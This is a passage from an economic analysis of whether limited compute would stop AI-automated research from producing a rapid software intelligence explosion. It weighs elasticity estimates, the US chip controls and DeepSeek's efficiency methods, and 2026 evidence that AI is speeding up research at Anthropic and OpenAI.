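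Davidson argues that the compute bottleneck would stop AI progress only if it applied to every route to improvement. Abundant researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, design much better experiments, improve the software that surrounds a model and helps it carry out long tasks, or have models produce training data for their successors.

This works if the routes are alternatives, each able to carry progress a long way by itself. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case where they are not. Let a model need two processes with efficiencies $A_1$ and $A_2$, whose compute costs add up:

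$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

If each process uses half of the compute and AI researchers cut the second one's use to almost nothing, overall efficiency doubles and then stops rising. Some improvements also have a low limit. For example, code that uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. The likely result is what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which AI researchers quickly run out of improvements to make in the areas where they are best.

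In one recent test close to this question, AI agents tried to save compute by speeding up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found their first improvements cheaply, but progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, and an AI system that could fully replace a human researcher might not level off so soon.

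Davidson estimates that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, based on conversations with AI researchers about what abundant cognitive labour could do and on his view that a ceiling below 10 is implausible. The value of ρ within this range matters sooner than he suggests. He says it makes little difference until cognitive labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but with a thousandfold increase research is already three times as fast at ρ = 0 as at ρ = −0.2. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance of an explosion, which he defines as software alone multiplying the effective compute for training by at least 100,000 in under a year.

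### Near-frontier experiments

The idea that efficiency gains buy more experiments has an obvious weakness. Researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and better algorithms make the best models more powerful too. Whitfill and Wu define the number of near-frontier experiments as

$$E = x\,\frac{K}{K_{\text{tra}}}$$

where K is research compute, $K_{\text{tra}}$ is the compute for training the largest models, and x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. If results from models a thousandth of the full size are reliable, x is 1,000.

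Suppose a developer has as much research compute as training compute, and a useful experiment takes 1 per cent of the compute used in the largest training run. The developer can run 100 such experiments. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, the experiments and the largest training run can both produce models that would once have needed twice the compute. An experiment at 1 per cent of the new frontier therefore still takes 1 per cent of the chips, and the developer can still run 100. Because efficiency doesn't change this number, m is zero, and explosive growth again requires φ above 1 if near-frontier experiments and cognitive labour are complements. Using data on AI companies, Whitfill and Wu reach opposite conclusions about σ depending on whether they count raw compute or near-frontier experiments.

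Davidson's first reply is that researchers might learn to extrapolate from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of a developer's compute, which would raise x in the formula. Whitfill and Wu treat x as constant, so its size has no effect on the explosion condition. But if x grows in proportion to $A^m$, the condition is again φ + mλ > 1. Directed technical change predicts that abundant researchers would work on raising x, because that would augment the scarce input, compute.

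His second reply is that if near-frontier experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years, and it has not. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute in that time, so the world can run fewer such experiments than before. This argument counts against the strictest version of the objection, in which x is constant and thinking cannot replace experiments at all. It is weaker against a moderate version, because the number of researchers also rose greatly and may have made up for the loss. The world total may also be the wrong count, since a single company with a growing budget could have kept running as many near-frontier experiments as before.

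The objection still leaves doubt about how far x can rise. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained older language models with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to larger scales. They estimate that two innovations account for 88 per cent of the efficiency gains from 2017 to 2023, measured in logarithms. One was the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both save a larger proportion of compute in larger training runs.

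An innovation of this kind can look unimportant in a small experiment. Researchers might still notice it by testing several small sizes and seeing its advantage grow, but they would have to trust that the trend continues well beyond the sizes they tested. More cognitive labour could improve such predictions but could not confirm them without some large runs, so x may stop rising long before cognitive labour does.

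### Directed technical change in models of AI research

As of 2026, economists have done little to apply directed technical change to AI research. Tadepalli's model, published in October, produces an explosion in 49 per cent of simulations. It includes only the compute that runs automated researchers and leaves out experiments, so the figure doesn't account for the bottleneck discussed here. Tadepalli leaves to future research how a developer would divide its compute between uses. In September, Cunningham and colleagues likewise listed directed technical change among the things they had not yet included.

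Their appendix does contain a short argument on the subject, prompted by the finding that past innovations worked best at large scale. They illustrate it with an extreme case, in which AI capability C depends on the quality of algorithms A and on training compute T:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until the developer has more compute. If real algorithms were like this, automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would soon be unable to raise capability any further.

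But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that algorithms may favour large training runs because developers kept expanding their compute. Researchers who expected little compute would have had no reason to look for algorithms that need huge runs, and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, people or AI systems might develop algorithms that make ever better use of small runs. The paper says rapid self-improvement might then still be possible, but "only via some kind of 'directed technical change'".

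This application of Hicks's proposition to AI is plausible, but it is only a paragraph of reasoning and includes no estimate of how much slower progress would be in the new direction. Algorithms that work best at large scale may instead have been the easiest to find, in which case a shortage of compute would not make good small-scale algorithms easier to discover. Data from years when compute was always growing cannot distinguish between these explanations. Cunningham and colleagues note that academic groups, which have far fewer chips, already work to some extent on making better use of small training runs. Comparing the academic groups' discoveries with those of the large companies would be a more direct test, though the two also differ in staff and funding.

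## Evidence from AI companies

How much a shortage of compute would hold back automated researchers depends partly on σ between research compute and cognitive labour. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure it with 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company does its research as cheaply as possible, the compute it uses per employee should follow

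$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \text{constant} + \sigma\,\ln\frac{w}{r}$$

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. For example, if compute halves in price relative to staff and σ is 2.58, the company will use about six times as much compute per employee.

### Two answers from the same spending

An estimate of 2.58 is what Whitfill and Wu found, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and staff look like strong substitutes. They then replaced raw compute with near-frontier experiments, to allow for the objection that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. The price of such an experiment rises with the compute used for training runs, $K_{\text{tra}}$, so the equation becomes

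$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \text{constant} + \sigma\,\ln\frac{w}{r} + (1-\sigma)\ln K_{\text{tra}}$$

This version gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. In theory, σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is within one standard error of zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

Both estimates reflect compute's growing share of what these companies spend on research. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and an input that gets cheaper can take a larger share of spending only if σ is above 1. But training runs grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to staff. When the input is measured in these experiments, the growing share means that σ must be below 1.

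Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods.

| | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to predict each company's wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

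Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but with different compute prices, the inputs are estimated to be weak complements even in the raw-compute version. The estimate for 2020 onwards is too imprecise to rule out a σ of 1.

They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training compute every year. This was OpenAI's ratio in 2024, as reported by the news site The Information. A fairly large error in this assumption would not overturn the raw-compute result. At a σ of 2.58, a tenfold rise in wages relative to compute prices corresponds to a 380-fold rise in compute per employee. If the ratio of research to training compute had fallen tenfold over the same period, the true rise would be 38-fold and σ would still be about 1.6.

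The assumption does more damage to the second version. The number of near-frontier experiments depends on the ratio of research to training compute, so fixing the ratio means that the number never changes. Substituting $K = K_{\text{tra}}/3$ into the second equation and rearranging gives

$$\ln H = \text{constant} + \sigma\,\ln\frac{r K_{\text{tra}}}{w}$$

Research compute is no longer part of the estimate, which now depends on how the number of staff changed. The staff figures include people in operations and product teams as well as researchers. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot.

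They also suggest choosing between the versions by adding training compute to the equation. If the raw-compute version were right, this should not change the estimate of σ, but the estimate changes greatly. The test is weak because their figure for training compute is three times the figure for research compute already on the left-hand side.

Neither equation includes a term for technology, so both have the identification problem that Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez described. Around 2020, AI companies learned that larger models reliably perform better, which made compute more valuable to them at any price. A regression that omits this change will treat the resulting purchases as an effect of cheap compute and overstate σ.

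### Chip controls as a shortage of compute

In October 2022 the United States barred exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024. Like the cotton blockade, the resulting shortage had a political cause and affected some developers much more than others. If scarcity directs invention, Chinese researchers should have turned towards methods that save compute.

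Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found signs that the 2022 U.S. export controls on chips led Chinese AI researchers to work more on saving scarce inputs. They searched AI papers for titles and abstracts that linked an efficiency technique to a limit on, for example, compute, memory or training cost. After the controls, the number of Chinese contributions on these topics rose relative to the number of American ones. The topics included compressing models, making them cheaper to run, fine-tuning only a small part of a model, and running models on phones and other small devices.

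However, the study compares numbers of contributions rather than shares of each country's research. Suppose China and the United States each produce 1,000 AI papers, a tenth of them on efficiency. If China's output doubles and the share stays the same, China will produce 100 more efficiency papers than the United States, even though neither country has shifted its research towards efficiency. China's AI research did grow rapidly in these years. Jin and colleagues also counted each author of a paper separately, so larger teams would also raise a country's number. The topics they highlight mostly save compute when people adapt or use a finished model, which is different from saving it in research.

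Jin and colleagues also looked at GitHub, a site where developers share code. They compared how often developers forked projects, or copied them to work on, in the weeks around four American policy changes. Forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project per week among developers they classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those they classed as American.

The study inferred each developer's country from the time of day, counting activity up to about 6 p.m. as Chinese and later activity as American. GitHub records times in UTC, so the Chinese group includes most of the European and Indian working day and part of the American morning. One of the four policy changes, the CHIPS and Science Act, mainly subsidised American chipmaking. DeepSeek also released its V3 model less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls, and excitement about it alone could have increased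 forking. The gap between the two groups was widest around the controls that directly restricted advanced chips, as we would expect if scarcity were the cause. However, forking an existing project is adoption rather than invention. Chinese government plans had also promoted open-source software since well before 2022.

Jin and colleagues describe these patterns as associations. The study of the 2007 export rule could compare importers of controlled products with importers of products that officials had dropped from the list. The chip controls affected every Chinese AI developer at once, so no similar comparison group exists.

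### What DeepSeek saved

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known example of an efficient model built under the US export controls. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. To comply with the 2022 rules, Nvidia had given the H800 slower connections between chips than the American version, but each chip could do most AI calculations at about the same speed.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes several ways of saving compute, two of which the company had already used in its V2 model.

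| Method | How it works | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Each piece of text passes through only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters | V2 cost 42.5% less to train than DeepSeek's earlier 67-billion-parameter model, which used all its parameters |
| Multi-head latent attention | The model stores a compressed record of the text it has already read | V2 needed 93.3% less memory for this record |
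| 8-bit arithmetic | Most of the large calculations use numbers half as long as usual | Up to twice the speed for those calculations |
| DualPipe | Chips exchange data while they calculate instead of stopping to wait | Hides nearly all of the communication time |
| Multi-token prediction | The model predicts two pieces of text at a time | Generates text about 1.8 times as fast |

These gains do not multiply together, because some reduce the cost of training and others the cost of running the model. The 42.5 per cent figure also comes from comparing two whole models that differed in several ways.

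DualPipe is the best evidence of a response to the controls. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that the H800's slow connections led DeepSeek to avoid one common way of splitting work between chips and to rely more on others, including DualPipe. These choices saved communication between chips, the specific input that the controls had made scarce.

V3's full training took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. That figure leaves out the earlier research and the experiments DeepSeek used to develop these methods. V3 is therefore evidence that a developer short of chips can save a lot of training compute with such methods, but not that it can develop them with little research compute.

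Many of the techniques DeepSeek combined had come from developers with plenty of chips. Google researchers published an influential version of mixture of experts in 2017, Nvidia and others had developed 8-bit arithmetic for AI training, and researchers at Meta had proposed multi-token prediction earlier in 2024. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that V3's cost was about in line with the existing trend. He runs a competitor and was also defending the controls, but his argument deserves weight because efficiency was improving quickly at American companies too.

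The shortage was also incomplete. Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia's H800 chip until the rules changed in October 2023, and Nvidia then made the H20 for them. When the United States began requiring licences for the H20, Nvidia wrote off billions of dollars of inventory, which suggests it had expected to sell many more of the chips.

Chinese developers may also have saved research effort through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. To the extent that Chinese developers relied on distillation, their efficiency came partly from experiments that American companies had paid for.

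A better test than looking at one efficient Chinese model would be to compare how quickly Chinese and American developers improved their training efficiency before and after October 2022.

### How fast efficiency improves

Algorithmic efficiency usually means how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) put the results of many tests on a single scale so that they could compare models that had never been evaluated on the same test. They estimated how much of the improvement came from more training compute and how much from better software. According to Epoch AI's summary, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about six every year.

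The estimate varies with the method. An earlier study led by Ho, covering 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of training, found a threefold yearly fall. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated a yearly fall of between 16-fold and 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. It measured how much less compute later models needed to match an earlier model's ability. A reader of the LessWrong version objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, produced most of this result. Their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with less compute without being unusually efficient. Sixfold is a more reasonable figure for progress by the most efficient developers.

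Anthropic has since released information that supports the same conclusion. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has contributed more to the growth in capabilities in recent years than extra compute has. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable at the time, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is less than outsiders had generally guessed. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, suggests that the largest models may well have used more.

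Efficiency measures that count only training compute also miss compute used elsewhere. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models that were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. On Anthropic's version of a general capability index, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149. The later two had learned to reason at length before answering. This is an advance, but it uses more compute for every answer, so part of the apparent saving in training compute is a shift to a later stage.

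This progress came while compute was getting cheaper and AI companies were buying more of it every year, so it is poor evidence that scarcity causes compute-saving invention. Acemoglu's market-size effect would explain it better, because a method that saves 10 per cent of training compute is worth far more to a company that spends billions on compute than to one that spends millions.

### Do the gains depend on growing compute?

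If past efficiency gains depended on ever-larger training runs, they are weak evidence of what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Gundlach and colleagues found that two innovations whose benefits grow with scale accounted for most of the gains up to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* draws on their work and points out that one of the two, a better balance between model size and training data, corrected a mistake researchers had been making until 2022. This correction can only happen once, so it is a doubtful basis for projecting further gains at any scale.

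Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that spending on compute also produces better algorithms. Both compute and the length of tasks that AI agents can complete grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Given their assumption, this implies that progress on task length is proportional to growth in compute, so slower growth in compute would slow progress on task length. But two steady trends cannot show that one depends on the other, as the critics of Hayami and Ruttan pointed out about fertiliser. The model's assumptions also rule out an explosion driven by software alone, so the model is not evidence against one.

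Kaplan's disclosure is some evidence that the dependence is weaker now. If Anthropic could advance the frontier without exceptionally large training runs, its recent methods must work well at moderate scale. But the company may have used far more compute for the experiments that led to those methods, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### Did progress speed up in 2026?

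AI systems did a growing share of AI companies' research in 2026. This provides early, limited evidence of what happens when the supply of cognitive labour grows faster than usual.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI research was speeding up at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) summarises the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the test results, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, which implies that algorithmic efficiency was improving faster. It tentatively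 attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Training compute is not the same as research compute, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

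$$L^{0.55} K^{0.45}$$

where L is research labour, human or AI, and K is research compute. If K does not change, L has to rise 3.5-fold to double the pace of progress. If K doubles too, L only has to double. Allowing for extra research compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half in Tadepalli's calculation. The formula is Cobb–Douglas, so it assumes that σ is 1, although he says his main conclusion does not depend on this particular equation.

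In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson concludes that the twofold speed-up is evidence against only the most extreme view of the compute bottleneck, in which extra research labour hardly helps. He finds it more plausible that compute would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and a twofold speed-up is too small to test that. The speed-up also provides little evidence about whether algorithms would keep improving if training runs stopped growing.

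The acceleration may have a different cause. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best models' scores began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, at about the time companies started training models to reason. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this acceleration was mainly at OpenAI. Anthropic's came in late 2025 and was about the same size, perhaps because Anthropic benefited from the same training methods later. This fits METR's view that factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025, but it leaves open what sustained the pace afterwards.

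The change is even sharper in OpenAI's data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published how well 13 OpenAI models predicted a fixed set of text from the company's own code after the first stage of training, measured in log-perplexity, where lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

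Log-perplexity had barely improved before the change. GPT-5.2 was little better on it than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training, then solved the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once, along with more compute. Log-perplexity is not adjusted for compute, so a larger training run lowers it just as a better algorithm does. That makes it weaker evidence than METR's study of Anthropic that efficiency gains have sped up.

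### Savings found by AI systems

More direct evidence comes from cases in which an AI system found a way to save compute. The best documented case is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes programs, tests them and improves the most successful ones. Whitfill and Wu cite its discovery of a method that cut the training time of a large language model by 1 per cent. Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made a common calculation in the Gemini models 23 per cent faster. It also found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources.

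Both inventions do save compute, and at Google's scale the savings are worth a lot of money. But neither came from a shortage that researchers could compare with a period when compute was plentiful, and both savings are small relative to ordinary progress. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it gains 1 per cent about every two days. In the Gemini case, making the calculation 23 per cent faster saved 1 per cent of training time. The calculation must therefore have taken up only about 5 per cent of that time, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved.
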